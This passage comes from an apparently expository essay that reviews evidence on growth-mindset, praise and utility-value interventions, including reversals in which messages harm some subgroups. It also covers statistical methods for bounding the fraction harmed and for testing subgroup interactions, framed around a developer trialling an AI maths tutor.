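Both corrections become less accurate when the true effect varies between studies, as Macnamara and Burgoyne acknowledge. Small trials may also have larger effects for a good reason, such as more intensive teaching. Macnamara and Burgoyne tested 11 moderators, and only the number of sessions was significant. The effect rose by about 0.01 per session. This pattern disappeared in the studies where mindsets measurably shifted, so it gives developers little reason to expect a larger effect from an assistant that talks to users every day.

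Macnamara and Burgoyne also looked at authors with a financial interest in good results, such as those who sold mindset programmes or gave paid talks about mindset. These authors' published effects averaged 0.18 and their unpublished ones 0.02, compared with −0.10 and 0.05 for other authors. This suggests that authors with a financial interest published selectively. But Macnamara and Burgoyne made the comparison after noticing the pattern in their data, and the two groups did not differ reliably when published and unpublished work were combined. Their finding needs to be tested on new data as much as any subgroup result in the trials they criticise.

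### Who chose the focal groups

Burnette and colleagues relied on the original researchers to define the focal group, which might be students with a fixed mindset in one trial and students from an ethnic minority in another. If researchers chose the group after seeing the results, they may have picked whichever group happened to do well.

If a programme has no effect and its developer divides users into five groups, each with 100 people given the programme and 100 in the comparison condition, the best-looking group will on average show an effect of about 0.16 standard deviations by chance alone. That is slightly more than Burnette and colleagues found in focal groups. This does not prove that selection produced their result, but pooling many results chosen because they looked favourable would not remove the bias.

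Even without such selection, a developer cannot learn whom to target from an average across different focal groups. The average shows that the groups researchers favoured did better, but not whether low grades, poverty or a fixed mindset made the difference. The condition about good delivery is also a problem, because researchers can easily decide after a disappointing trial that the teachers ran the programme badly.

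The National Study provides better evidence, since Yeager and colleagues named lower achievers in their plan. Macnamara and Burgoyne object that Yeager's team wrote the plan after analysing data from about 760 participants. This weakens the plan's protection against hindsight but does not remove it, because the full sample was more than 16 times as large. Macnamara and Burgoyne also point out that the main paper did not test whether lower achievers gained more than higher achievers. A significant gain in only one group does not establish that the groups differ.

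### The reply and the critics' answer

Tipton, Bryan and colleagues (2023), in *Why Meta-Analyses of Growth Mindset and Other Interventions Should Follow Best Practices*, objected that analysts too often ask only whether a programme works. They think analyses should focus on how much effects vary, which an overall average can hide.

Tipton and colleagues favoured the method of Burnette and colleagues, which keeps several results from each study and tests moderators together in a meta-regression, an equation that predicts the size of an effect from features of the study, such as the students' grades and the quality of delivery. Testing these features together helps when they tend to coincide, for example if the programmes for struggling students were also the best run. When Tipton and colleagues applied this method to Macnamara and Burgoyne's data, they found a significant benefit for at-risk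 students.

Macnamara and Burgoyne, in *A Spotlight on Bias in the Growth Mindset Intervention Literature*, answered that the reanalysis had changed the data as well as the method. By their count, it altered information in 22 of the 63 studies, not counting the separation of results they had merged. One disputed change concerned pupils starting high school. Macnamara and Burgoyne had classed them as medium risk even if their grades were good, because changing schools is itself a challenge. According to them, Tipton and colleagues moved two of these samples to low risk but left similar ones from Yeager's trials at medium risk. The average effect was −0.02 in the samples that were moved and 0.31 in those from Yeager's trials. Either label is reasonable for a pupil with good grades at a new school, but using both without a stated rule can create an apparent benefit for those "at risk".

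Macnamara and Burgoyne then applied the rival method to their own unaltered data. The average effect was 0.07 across all studies, 0.03 in studies where mindsets had shifted and −0.003 in the best studies. The method of grouping results therefore explains little of the disagreement about averages. But they could not test their 11 moderators together, because they estimate that this would take more than 200 effect sizes, about twice as many as they had. Their answer leaves open who benefits, the question Tipton and colleagues thought most important.

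Oyserman (2023), in *Culturally fluent theories*, suggests that favourable claims about mindset may receive less scrutiny because people reason less critically about ideas that fit their culture's assumptions, and growth mindset feels familiar and right to many readers. This doesn't show which estimate is correct, but it is a good reason to check favourable results as carefully as disappointing ones. The pooled averages are consistent with the small benefit seen in the National Study. The case for a larger benefit among struggling students depends more on that study than on the pooled focal groups.

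### Counting individuals

Even a reliable average for struggling students would hide differences among them. *Individual Responses versus Aggregate Group-Level Results* re-examines three papers with public data on individual participants. Only two of Macnamara and Burgoyne's 63 studies had such data. For each claim in the papers, the researchers calculated the percentage of people whose results agreed with it, showed no difference or went the other way. For a claim that students' grades improved, they counted the students whose grades rose, stayed the same or fell. When the claim was that the programme group outperformed the comparison group, they compared students across the groups, so chance alone would give about 50% agreement. Many students' and teachers' results went against the papers' claims.

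These percentages are useful for correcting claims that a programme works for nearly everyone, but they do not measure how many people it helped or harmed. A programme that raised every student's score by exactly 0.05 standard deviations would harm nobody. A randomly chosen student from the programme would still score lower than a randomly chosen comparison student 48.6% of the time, because students differ so much to begin with.

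Counting whose grades rose or fell has a similar weakness, because a count of improved grades would miss any benefit from preventing a decline. In a much-cited trial that Blackwell, Trzesniewski and Dweck published in 2007, the grades of the 48 pupils in the programme did not rise, but those of the 43 comparison pupils fell. The programme may have prevented a decline, but this is uncertain because the result was no longer significant when Macnamara and Burgoyne accounted for whole classes having been assigned together.

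### What international surveys can add

Surveys reach far more students than trials do. *Relationships between growth mindsets and math achievement across socioeconomic status* (Charoensilp, Kim and Sriutaisuk, 2025) analysed data on 507,588 students aged 15 in 74 countries. The data came from the 2022 round of PISA, an international assessment in which students take a maths test and answer questions about their mindset.

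In most countries, students with a stronger growth mindset scored higher in maths, even after accounting for family background. The correlation, which can range from −1 to 1, varied widely. It was 0.28 in the United States, 0.01 in Italy and −0.05 in Poland. In some countries the link was stronger among richer students, and in others among poorer ones. Earlier studies also conflicted. In Chile, students from poorer families who held a growth mindset scored about as well as richer classmates, while in the Philippines the link appeared only among well-off students.

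These data are evidence against the assumption that a growth mindset goes with higher achievement mainly among disadvantaged students everywhere. They cannot show how changing students' beliefs would affect their achievement, because doing well in maths may persuade students that ability can grow, and a good school may encourage both the belief and the achievement. The figures therefore don't establish that teaching a growth mindset would lower scores in Poland or raise them much in the United States.

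The same caution applies to differences between social groups. If the belief is more strongly linked to success among richer students, the reason might be that they can act on it more easily, perhaps because they have better schools or private tutors. Success might also strengthen their belief more. Only the first explanation would give a developer reason to expect larger gains among richer users, and a trial would have to test it.

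### Making the claim testable

An assistant's developer can divide users in many more ways than the researchers in these trials could, for example by age, time of use or anything they type. With so many groups, at least one will nearly always appear to benefit. If the developer notices the benefit only after looking at the results, it is only a hypothesis to test on new users.

The developer should also identify the group before users first talk to the assistant, for example from last term's grades. If a designed system instead labels pupils as "struggling" from what they say during the trial, its replies affect what they say, so the pupils who get that label may no longer be comparable with those who get it in the comparison condition.

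The claim that a system works for those who need it is untestable if the developer decides who needed it after seeing the results. For the maths assistant, a testable version might be that, among pupils in the bottom third of their class last term, end-of-year grades will be at least 0.10 standard deviations higher with the growth lessons than with accurate feedback on their work. The developer could add that this benefit will be at least 0.05 standard deviations larger than the other pupils' benefit. If the whole confidence interval for either figure is below its threshold, the claim has failed. If the interval includes the threshold, the result is inconclusive, and the developer needs more data before telling struggling pupils that the assistant is especially good for them.

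## Experiments in which the effect reversed for some people

In the National Study of Learning Mindsets, pupils in less supportive schools gained little or nothing from the programme, but it did not clearly harm them. A reversal is worse, because the same treatment helps one group and harms another. Psychologists have reported reversals for several kinds of message that an AI assistant might easily give, including compliments, praise for a piece of work and reminders that a subject is useful. If the reports are right, a system built to change users' beliefs about themselves could improve the average outcome and still hurt the users its makers most wanted to help. But most of the experiments were small, and some of the results did not replicate.

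### Positive self-statements

Self-help books often advise people to repeat flattering statements about themselves. Wood, Perunovic and Lee (2009), in *Positive Self-Statements*, tested this advice in two experiments. In one, as Time magazine describes it, participants whose self-esteem the researchers had already rated wrote about their feelings for four minutes. Some heard a bell every 15 seconds, their cue to tell themselves, "I am a lovable person." Among people with low self-esteem, those who repeated the statement felt worse than those who did not. People with high self-esteem felt slightly better for repeating it.

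Wood and colleagues also asked some people to think only about how the statement was true, and others to think about how it was both true and not true. Among people with low self-esteem, those who thought only about how it was true again felt worse than the others. This comparison is harder to interpret, because the balanced exercise may have helped one group without the one-sided exercise hurting the other. They concluded that positive self-statements may backfire for the people who seem to need them most.

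One possible explanation is self-verification theory, which holds that people prefer to confirm their existing views of themselves, even unflattering ones. Someone who feels unlovable may respond to the statement that they are lovable by thinking of evidence against it. National Geographic's *The peril of positive thinking* reports Wood's view, a suggestion rather than a finding, that specific statements such as "I choose good gifts for people" may be safer than "I'm a generous person" because they are hard to dispute. By the same reasoning, an assistant might do better to tell a discouraged pupil that their last three fractions answers were right than that they are good at maths.

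The reversal is now in doubt. Flynn and Bordieri (2020), in *On the failure to replicate past findings regarding positive affirmations and self-esteem*, repeated the comparison between a positive statement and no statement with about 225 people at a university. The groups did not differ afterwards in mood or in how they felt about themselves, and participants' usual self-esteem did not affect this result. If half the participants had below-average self-esteem, the experiment had about an 80% chance of detecting harm of 0.5 standard deviations among them, but it could easily have missed a smaller harm.

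In a second experiment, with about 237 people, Flynn and Bordieri compared positive statements with writing about one's values. They found no difference in mood, self-esteem or completion of a goal over three days. Because the experiment had no untreated group, the result cannot show whether both exercises helped, both did harm or neither had any effect.

*Sustaining the integrity of the threatened self* reports a Dutch trial of a spoken self-affirmation exercise, in which people reflect on values or strengths that matter to them. The participants were 174 people applying for social assistance in Maastricht. Most earlier trials of self-affirmation had reported benefits. On average, this exercise did not change participants' self-worth, stress, job searching, self-efficacy or cognitive performance, but it lowered their sense of belonging in society. Among applicants with better prospects of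 finding work, it increased negative feelings about their own worth.

A developer who looked for harm only among the applicants furthest from employment would have missed it. However, the researchers compared many subgroups, and only two of the results remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests. They suggest that the exercise may have threatened applicants' social identity, but leave that for future studies to test.

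### Inflated praise

Assistants are more likely to praise users than to have them repeat compliments to themselves. In *That's not Just Beautiful—That's Incredibly Beautiful!* (2014), Brummelman, Thomaes and colleagues studied inflated praise, which uses a word such as "incredibly" or "perfect" to signal a very positive judgement. They first asked 712 adults, nearly all Dutch, to write praise for imaginary children. The adults inflated 33% of their praise for children with low self-esteem, compared with 18% for children with high self-esteem. Parents showed a similar tendency when the researchers filmed them doing maths exercises with their own children. A developer who instructs an assistant to be especially encouraging to discouraged users may be building in the same tendency to inflate praise.

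To find out what such praise does, the researchers asked 240 children aged 8 to 12 at a Dutch science museum to copy a painting by Van Gogh. Each child then received a note from a "professional painter", whom the researchers had invented. The note called the drawing "incredibly beautiful", called it "beautiful" or did not judge it. Next, the children chose one picture to draw from each of four pairs. In every pair, one picture was easy, while the other was difficult but would teach them a lot.

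Children with lower self-esteem chose fewer difficult pictures after inflated praise and more after modest praise. The effects were small. For each standard deviation lower in self-esteem, children chose about 0.26 fewer difficult pictures out of four after inflated praise and 0.29 more after modest praise. Inflated praise led to reliably fewer difficult choices than modest praise only among children whose self-esteem was more than 1.3 standard deviations below average. If self-esteem follows a bell curve, that is about one child in ten, or roughly eight children in each of the three groups. The estimate for these children depends heavily on the straight line the researchers fitted to everyone's scores.

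Even the children with low self-esteem found the inflated praise as sincere as the modest praise, so they do not seem to have rejected it as untrue. Brummelman and colleagues think that the inflated praise set a standard the children feared they could not meet next time, although the researchers did not measure this fear. They also point out that praise for a drawing need not conflict with a child's low opinion of themselves as a person. Children might still disbelieve a compliment about something they doubt in themselves.

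Eight years later, the same lead researcher used a different task at the museum. In *Parental praise and children's exploration* (Brummelman, Grapsas and van der Kooij, 2022), 202 children copied a line in virtual reality 60 times. They could not see what they had drawn and learned only whether each attempt had succeeded. Halfway through, a parent told each child "You did well!", said they did "incredibly well" or gave no praise. The researchers measured how much the children varied their movements after a failure, which is a way of searching for a better movement.

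This time, the effect of inflated praise did not detectably depend on self-esteem. Modest praise made children with low self-esteem explore more than inflated praise or no praise did. In both experiments, these children responded better to modest praise than to inflated praise, but neither experiment provides good evidence that inflated praise is worse for them than no praise. The results are better evidence that modest praise helps these children than that inflated praise hurts them.

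Modest praise also made children with high self-esteem explore less. The researchers had not predicted this, but it resembled a pattern in the drawing experiment. They suggest that confident children may have wondered why others did not rate them as highly as they rated themselves. An independent team would need to repeat the result before a developer relied on it. The task was also too short to show whether exploring more improved children's accuracy.

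*The Praise Paradox* (Brummelman, Crocker and Bushman, 2016) extends the warning to praise for personal qualities, such as "You're smart!" A developer could compare lavish, modest and no praise in one trial. With only lavish praise and no praise to compare, the developer might find no harm and miss that modest praise would have worked better.

### Telling doubtful students that a subject is useful

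Teachers often try to motivate students by explaining what a subject is good for. The effect of this explanation may depend on how confident students are of succeeding, which is a belief about themselves. In *What if I can't?*, Durik, Shechter and colleagues (2014) taught college students a technique for multiplying numbers in their heads. Some students received instructions that also described the technique's uses. In the first experiment, with 62 students, this information had a positive effect on those who expected to do well and a negative effect on those who did not.

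Asher (2023), in *Utility Value Plays a Powerful Role in the Development of Interest*, describes a possible reason. A skill is useful to people only if they believe they can perform it, and hearing how much it matters may feel threatening to those who doubt they can. If so, raising students' confidence first should change how they respond. Durik and colleagues tested this with another 148 students by boosting some students' expectations before the message about usefulness. The results again supported the role of confidence, and they are better evidence than the first experiment's because the researchers changed confidence themselves.

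Asher then ran seven laboratory experiments in which undergraduates learned a statistical method and some heard about its value in various careers. The message increased interest but not test performance. A trial in several hundred school algebra classrooms had much the same result. These averages do not show whether the message harmed students who doubted their ability.

A teacher can ask students to work out why a subject matters instead of telling them. Hulleman, Kosovich and colleagues (2017) had college students connect their course to their own lives, which raised interest and performance among low performers. This seemed to offer a way to avoid the reversal, since students who find their own reasons can choose ones they believe.

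However, *Unintended consequences of framing a utility-value intervention in two-year colleges* (Canning, Priniski and Harackiewicz, 2019) found the opposite in a randomised trial of writing exercises about the usefulness of course material. The trial took place at two-year colleges, where students' backgrounds vary more than in earlier samples. Struggling students who did the exercises became less interested in the course, and saw less use in it, than struggling students who did a control assignment. The trial also compared examples that seemed to come from other students with examples that seemed to come from the instructor. The student examples made the course more interesting for those who were doing well, but struggling students earned lower grades with them than with the instructor's examples. Perhaps it discouraged them to read that classmates found the material useful when they could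 not follow it. This comparison does not show that struggling students would have earned higher grades without any exercise.

A larger trial found a milder side effect. In *Learning Contexts Matter*, Totonchi, Sutter and colleagues gave community college students two writing activities of about 15 minutes each during a maths course. Among the 2,240 students they analysed, the activities made maths seem more relevant, and students who found it more relevant went on to achieve more. But the activities also slightly lowered students' expectations of success. Totonchi and colleagues recruited 3,919 students but excluded those who completed neither of the later surveys, so the results may not apply to the least engaged.

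The activities worked only where students felt that their instructors did little to show the value of maths. The national study found the reverse: the mindset programme raised maths grades among pupils with growth-minded teachers. Totonchi and colleagues also cite a trial in which a social-belonging programme raised scores only among students whose teaching assistants had a fixed mindset. A developer therefore cannot assume in advance whether an unsupportive classroom will stop a message from working or is where students most need to hear it.

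### A mindset programme for pupils with good grades

In *How Not to Do a Mindset Intervention*, Orosz, Péter-Szarka and colleagues (2017) tested a mindset programme on Hungarian pupils who were already doing fairly well, with an average grade of 3.72 out of 5. After four hours of training, teachers gave five weekly lessons on growth mindset. Other teachers gave similar lessons on why bystanders fail to help in emergencies.

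Three weeks after the lessons ended, pupils in the programme scored 7.39 on a ten-point scale of growth mindset about intelligence, and the comparison pupils scored 5.99. Most of the gap arose because the comparison pupils' scores had fallen from 7.32. Pupils in the programme were also less likely to feel that school was a waste of time. Orosz and colleagues report that all the benefits had gone by the end of the school year and that grades had not improved.

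The benefit faded rather than reversed. The average grade went from 3.90 to 3.87 in the programme group and from 4.15 to 4.19 in the comparison group. If the programme had no effect on grades, a difference in change at least this large would occur by chance about 11% of the time. Even the fading is uncertain, because at the end of the year the groups still differed by 0.93 points on the mindset scale, about half a standard deviation, though the trial was too small for that to be statistically significant. Only 55 of the 112 pupils who began the study finished it. The researchers also assigned whole classes to one set of lessons or the other, so a few unusually good or bad teachers could have affected the results.

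Orosz and colleagues suggest that the programme came too late, because pupils in their second year of high school had already settled into ways of coping. This is a guess, and it would explain a lack of lasting benefit better than it would explain harm. They also suspect that five lessons gave pupils more chances to misread the message than a short programme would, for example by concluding that only effort matters. Months of conversation with an assistant would give users even more chances to misread it.

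### Why chance produces reversals

A small study can produce a convincing reversal even when a message has no effect on anyone. Suppose researchers test such a message on 62 people, the number in Durik and colleagues' first experiment, and compare the more confident half with the less confident half. The estimated effects in the two halves must differ by about one standard deviation to reach statistical significance. Because the true average effect is zero, a chance gap of that size will usually look like a benefit of about 0.5 standard deviations in one half and a harm of about 0.5 in the other, both of which would be large effects for a brief message.

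Testing many possible moderators makes such a reversal more likely, as does testing many focal groups, and researchers can easily explain it afterward. They could say that the message contradicted how people with low self-esteem saw themselves if that group did worse, or that it insulted people with high self-esteem if they did.

The reversal involving confidence and usefulness has the best support, because Durik and colleagues manipulated confidence and Canning and colleagues later found losses among struggling students in real courses. The evidence for it is still mixed, since the exercise used by Hulleman and colleagues helped low performers. The evidence on praise is suggestive, and the reversal from positive self-statements did not replicate in its most direct later test. These results justify checking for harm in particular groups, but not withholding praise or encouragement from them.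 Formal tests for a reversal need much larger samples than most of these studies had.

### Whom to watch and what to measure first

A well-meant message might do harm in at least four ways. Each would harm a different group of users, so a developer needs to collect different information for each before the first conversation.

**A message may contradict a firm self-view.** The users at risk are those who are sure of the negative belief about themselves that the message disputes. A general self-esteem score may miss them, since a confident person can be convinced that they are hopeless at maths, so the developer should ask about the specific belief and how certain the user is of it. If contradiction is the problem, a sweeping compliment should do more harm than a specific statement the user can check, which the developer could test by randomly assigning users to different wordings. The evidence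 for this mechanism is weak, given Flynn and Bordieri's results and the fact that children with low self-esteem found inflated praise sincere.

**Telling people they can change may imply that they are to blame for not having changed.** A pupil who types "I am just bad at maths" after months of extra lessons might take a lesson on growth as an accusation of laziness. So might people whose difficulties have causes largely outside their control, such as dyslexia or depression. None of the experiments described above measured blame, so this is a hypothesis to test in systems designed to change beliefs. Before people use such a system, the developer should ask what they have already tried, what they think caused the problem and how much they blame themselves. Afterwards, the developer should ask about blame again, separately from hope, because a message could increase both and a single well-being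 score might then show no change.

**A message may raise expectations that the user or the setting cannot meet.** Users who doubt that they can succeed are at risk if the assistant tells them how much success matters or praises them so highly that they fear the next attempt. The experiments on usefulness and praise give this some support. Users may also be at risk if the assistant encourages them to ask questions and correct mistakes but their teacher discourages both. There is less evidence for this, mainly the possible fall in some students' self-efficacy in the Argentine trial. Before the conversation, the developer should record the user's recent grades, the grade they expect next, and whether their teacher welcomes questions and gives credit for corrections. Disappointment takes time to develop, so the developer should measure outcomes again after the next real test.

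**A message may disrupt habits that already work.** Successful users would be at risk, such as a pupil who gives up an effective revision routine to try new strategies. Neither the Hungarian trial nor the grades of higher achievers in the national study showed this harm. The closest evidence is that confident children explored less after modest praise, which may have a different cause. The developer should record users' earlier grades, how they currently study and what they do after a poor mark. The trial also has to include successful users, because one limited to struggling pupils could not detect this harm.

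## What a trial can show about who is harmed

A randomised trial can show that a designed system helps its users on average, but not how many of them it harms, even if the developer has recorded everything about them that might matter. In an invented trial of the maths assistant's growth lessons, where a good outcome is passing the end-of-term test, 60% of pupils pass in the comparison condition and 65% pass with the lessons. Many developers would release the lessons on that result.

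The lessons harm a pupil, in the sense used here, if the pupil fails with them but would have passed without them. Nobody can observe both results, because each pupil takes the test either with the lessons or without them. Giving pupils the lessons one term and withholding them the next would not help much, since pupils cannot unlearn what the assistant has told them about themselves.

The trial therefore reveals only the difference between the share of pupils helped and the share harmed, which is five percentage points. Very different mixtures of pupils could produce it:

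| Type of pupil | If the lessons harm nobody | If they harm as many as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Passes either way | 60% | 25% |
| Passes only with the lessons (helped) | 5% | 40% |
| Passes only without the lessons (harmed) | 0% | 35% |
| Fails either way | 35% | 0% |

Kallus (2022) proves in *What's the Harm?* that a larger trial would not show which mixture is true. Unlimited data would give the two pass rates exactly, but both columns fit those rates. For the same reason, Kallus argues, an average effect of zero does not show that a change is harmless.

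### Bounds on the fraction harmed

The trial can still set limits on the fraction harmed. Let p0 be the rate of good outcomes without the system and p1 the rate with it. The system cannot harm more people than would have done well without it (p0), or more than do badly with it (1 − p1), so the upper bound is the smaller of the two. The lower bound is p0 − p1 if good outcomes are rarer with the system, and zero otherwise. In the example, the fraction harmed lies between 0 and 35%.

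Kallus narrows this range by working out the limits for each type of user and then averaging over all users. The lower bound is the average of max(0, p0 − p1), and the upper bound is the average of min(p0, 1 − p1). Suppose the developer measured self-esteem before the trial, and the results differ between pupils who scored low and the rest:

| Pupils | Share of all pupils | Pass without lessons | Pass with lessons | Fraction harmed |
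|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low self-esteem | 20% | 50% | 35% | 15% to 50% |
| Others | 80% | 62.5% | 72.5% | 0% to 27.5% |
| All | 100% | 60% | 65% | 3% to 32% |

The average effect is still a gain of five points, but the developer now knows that the lessons harm at least 3% of all pupils. The upper bound on that share hardly changes, because self-esteem does not predict well who will pass. Characteristics that predict the result better, such as last term's marks, could narrow the range further.

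Kallus applied the method to a French experiment on help for unemployed people. Switching everyone from privately run to publicly run job counselling would have slightly raised the share who found work within six months. The lower bound on the fraction harmed was zero without information about the jobseekers, but using that information raised it above zero, even after allowing for sampling error. The switch would therefore have kept some people from finding work within six months. The method cannot identify them, though a search could reasonably start with the types of jobseeker who did worse on average.

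When users are split into ever smaller types, the pass rate in a small group may fall by chance, and every such fall would raise the lower bound. Kallus guards against this by using one part of the data to predict which types lose and another part to measure the loss.

The upper bound is usually too pessimistic. Wu, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes*, point out that the fraction harmed reaches it only in extreme cases. In the example, the lessons could harm 35% of pupils only if no pupil would fail both with and without them. Wu and colleagues suggest adding an assumption about how strongly a person's two possible outcomes are correlated. If pupils who would pass without the lessons are at least as likely as other pupils to pass with them, the fraction harmed cannot exceed p0(1 − p1), which is 21% here, or about 20% if the assumption holds within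 both self-esteem groups. The assumption is reasonable for a maths test, because a pupil's ability affects the result with or without the lessons.

The same approach can raise the lower bound. If the correlation between the two outcomes were 0.5, the lessons would harm about 9% of pupils and help about 14%. No trial can measure this correlation, so a developer should report the fraction harmed for a range of plausible values.

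Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, object to ranking treatments by how many people they harm, because a count ignores how bad each harm is. They imagine three options for patients with latent tuberculosis:

- With no treatment, one patient in six dies within a year, and the others still have latent tuberculosis.
- Strong antibiotics cure half the patients, with side effects, and leave the other half with a highly drug-resistant form.
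- Weak antibiotics cure one patient in six without side effects and leave the others with a less resistant form.

At least half the patients do better on strong antibiotics than on none, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. Yet at least two-thirds do better with no treatment than on weak antibiotics. A doctor who compared two options at a time by counting how many patients do better on each would keep switching among the three. Sawant and Stensrud prefer to give each outcome a value and compare the average values, which always produces a consistent ranking.

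The circle cannot arise with a pass-or-fail outcome, because the share of users helped minus the share harmed always equals the average effect. It could arise if a developer compared three versions of an assistant on marks or well-being. The developer can avoid it by ranking the versions by average outcomes, with extra weight on serious harms, and treating the bounds as a warning that the average hides losses.

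### The case for planning around differences

The developer in the example found the loss only because the trial had recorded self-esteem. Bryan, Tipton and Yeager (2021), in *Behavioural science is unlikely to change the world without a heterogeneity revolution*, argue that researchers should plan from the start for heterogeneity, which is variation in the effect of one treatment between people or settings. They think this variation explains much of the disappointment when a promising programme does worse in later trials.

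The company Opower told American households how their energy use compared with their neighbours'. In 17 experiments with about 600,000 households, the message cut energy use by an average of 2%. The effect was markedly smaller when Opower extended the programme to another eight million households. The first communities were richer and keener to save energy, and their larger homes had easy ways to save it, such as heating a swimming pool less. An AI tutor's first users may also be unusual. If they are mostly confident pupils, an early trial could miss harm to less confident ones.

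Bryan and colleagues also warn that an average effect mostly reflects the largest group. Campaigns to raise voter turnout, for example, have worked better for the majority group than for minorities, which widened the gap in who votes. Few researchers collect the data needed to detect this. In a review of 154 studies of "nudges", which change how choices are presented, 98% recruited whoever was convenient, and only 18% reported even minimal information about participant characteristics that might alter the effect.

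They recommend that researchers measure possible moderators in the first small experiments, even if the sample is too small to test them. Before the next round, researchers should define the population they want to help and choose sites that resemble it. In the largest trials, they should recruit extra people from the groups they want to compare. The National Study of Learning Mindsets did this by including more very low-achieving and very high-achieving schools than a simple random draw would have.

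Searches for subgroups that respond differently to a treatment have a poor record. *How Not to Fool Ourselves About Heterogeneity of Treatment Effects* (von Hippel and Schuetze, 2025) reports that in four large replication projects, only one in five moderated effects held up, compared with half of average effects. A review of clinical trials found 117 claims about subgroups in the studies' abstracts. Researchers had tried to replicate five, and none held up.

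Von Hippel and Schuetze also note that effects tend to vary more when the average effect is large, and the average effect of mindset programmes is not large. If the average effect is near zero, then few people benefit, the benefit is small, or the treatment harms others. So a developer who says that a system with no average effect greatly helps half its users is also implying that it harms others.

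Neither side recommends ignoring differences between users. Von Hippel and Schuetze recommend testing a few moderators, each chosen for a clear reason, in samples large enough to show whether each one matters.

### How many users a subgroup comparison needs

Statisticians call a difference in effect between groups an interaction. Gelman (2023), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, explains why estimating one takes so many people. Suppose N users divide equally between two arms and also between two subgroups, and outcomes have a standard deviation of σ. The average effect is a difference between two means, each based on N/2 users. Its standard error, the typical size of the chance error in an estimate, is

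√(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N.

The interaction involves four means, each based on N/4 users. Its standard error is

√(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N,

which is twice as large.

Gelman then assumes that the interaction is half the size of the average effect. For example, one group might gain 25 points and the other 15, so that the average gain is 20 and the difference is 10. With half the signal and twice the error, the interaction's ratio of signal to error is a quarter of the average effect's. Errors shrink only with the square root of the sample size, so detecting the interaction as reliably as the average effect takes 4², or 16, times as many users. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting the average effect has only a 10% chance of detecting this interaction. When it does detect it, the estimate is on average more than three times the true size.

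The multiplier depends on the size of the interaction. It falls to 4 if the interaction equals the average effect, and to 1 if it is twice the average effect, as when one group gains 40 points and the other gains nothing. If one of two equal groups gains and the other loses, the interaction is always more than twice the average effect, because the gain and the loss partly cancel in the average but add up in the difference between the groups. It may then be easier to show that the groups differ than that the system works on average. Showing that one group is worse off is harder, because that estimate depends only on the group's members.

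With 1,000 pupils per arm, the maths trial would include 200 per arm with low self-esteem. The standard error of their 15-point loss is √(0.50 × 0.50/200 + 0.35 × 0.65/200), or about 4.9 points. The loss is about three standard errors, which chance would rarely produce. With 100 pupils per arm, only 20 in each arm would have low self-esteem, and the standard error would be about 15 points, as large as the loss. The loss would be statistically significant in only about one in six trials of that size, and these pupils would appear to benefit in about as many.

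Larger trials can mislead too if analysts look at each group separately. Project STAR, an experiment in 79 Tennessee schools, randomly assigned some children to small classes. In von Hippel and Schuetze's analysis, small classes raised reading scores by 0.31 standard deviations among black children and 0.15 among white children. They tested the difference between these effects and found that chance alone would produce one that large about 12% of the time. Many researchers had earlier concluded that black children benefited more.

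### Groups named before and after the results

Von Hippel and Schuetze note that testing 20 characteristics that make no difference gives a 64% chance of at least one false positive at the usual 5% threshold. According to the research-methods blog Data Colada, many published interactions probably arose when researchers with a disappointing result kept splitting the sample, for instance by father's age, until something became significant.

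Preregistering the groups prevents this, because readers can see how many comparisons the researchers planned, and the researchers can correct for that number. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no effect. The Holm correction multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. With 1,000 pupils per arm, the loss among pupils with low self-esteem has a p-value of about 0.002. If that were the smallest of 20 p-values, the corrected value would be about 0.04, still below the usual 0.05 threshold for significance, but if it were the smallest of 30, the corrected value would be about 0.06 and no longer significant.

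Von Hippel and Schuetze show how much this care can matter in a comparison of 92 Texas teacher-training programmes. Seven programmes seemed to raise or lower pupils' reading scores significantly, but chance alone would produce four or five such results. After they corrected for this, only one programme came close to significance. Some estimated effects were nearly 0.2 standard deviations, but none exceeded 0.02 after they pulled each estimate towards the average, moving the least precise estimates furthest.

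These corrections reduce false alarms but make real harm easier to miss, which is a serious drawback if the harm is severe. A sensible compromise is to preregister three or four groups at risk and correct only for those. The developer can still look at every other group, and may find harm in one that nobody thought to list. But this kind of search will probably exaggerate the group's loss, so the developer should treat an apparent loss as a reason for a new trial.

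The choice of scale can also affect which group seems to benefit more. If 95% of strong pupils already pass, the lessons cannot raise their pass rate by ten points, so weaker pupils may seem to benefit more only because they have more room to improve. A reversal in pass rates, where one group gains and another loses, is less sensitive to the scale, since a fall from 50% to 35% is a loss in both percentages and odds.

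### Testing for a reversal

In 1985, the statisticians Gail and Simon published the most widely used test for a reversal. Hudson and Shojaie (2020), in *Statistical Inference for Qualitative Interactions with Applications to Precision Medicine*, explain how it works with two groups. If both estimated effects point the same way, the test finds no evidence of a reversal. If they point in opposite directions, the analyst divides each by its standard error, squares the results and takes the smaller as the test statistic, T. The p-value is half the probability that a chi-squared variable with one degree of freedom exceeds T. A small p-value therefore requires both the gain and the loss to be large relative to their standard errors.

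With 1,000 pupils per arm, the loss among pupils with low self-esteem is about 3.1 standard errors and the gain among the other pupils is about 4.3. This makes T about 9.4 and the p-value about 0.001. The same pass rates in a trial with 100 pupils per arm would give a p-value of about 0.17. The larger trial would detect the reversal about 92% of the time, and the smaller one about 10%.

The test loses power as the number of groups grows. In simulations reported in *Nonparametric tests of treatment effect homogeneity for policy-makers* (2024), it detected fewer reversals with 50 groups than with 20. Tests for a reversal were also generally much less powerful than tests for any difference in the size of the effect.

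Zhao, Small and Su (2017) explain in *Multiple testing when many p-values are uniformly conservative* that when most groups clearly benefit, the usual corrections still count each of them as a chance for a false alarm about harm. Suppose 98 of 100 schools show strong benefits, and two show losses with p-values of 0.001. The simplest correction multiplies each p-value by 100, which raises 0.001 to 0.1. Zhao and colleagues instead set aside all p-values above a threshold, such as 0.5, and divide the rest by that threshold. Only two tests remain, so the corrected p-value is 0.001 / 0.5 × 2 = 0.004. This works if the groups' results are independent and the developer chose the threshold properly, rather than by searching for the most striking result.

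The choice of test can change the conclusion. *Simultaneous directional inference* (2023) reports that, on data Gail and Simon analysed, their test gives a p-value of 0.088 and a test by Zhao and colleagues gives 0.040. A developer should therefore choose the test before seeing the results. No such test can detect opposite effects within a group. If the lessons helped half the pupils with low self-esteem and harmed the other half equally, the group's average would not change.

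### Searching for groups with forests

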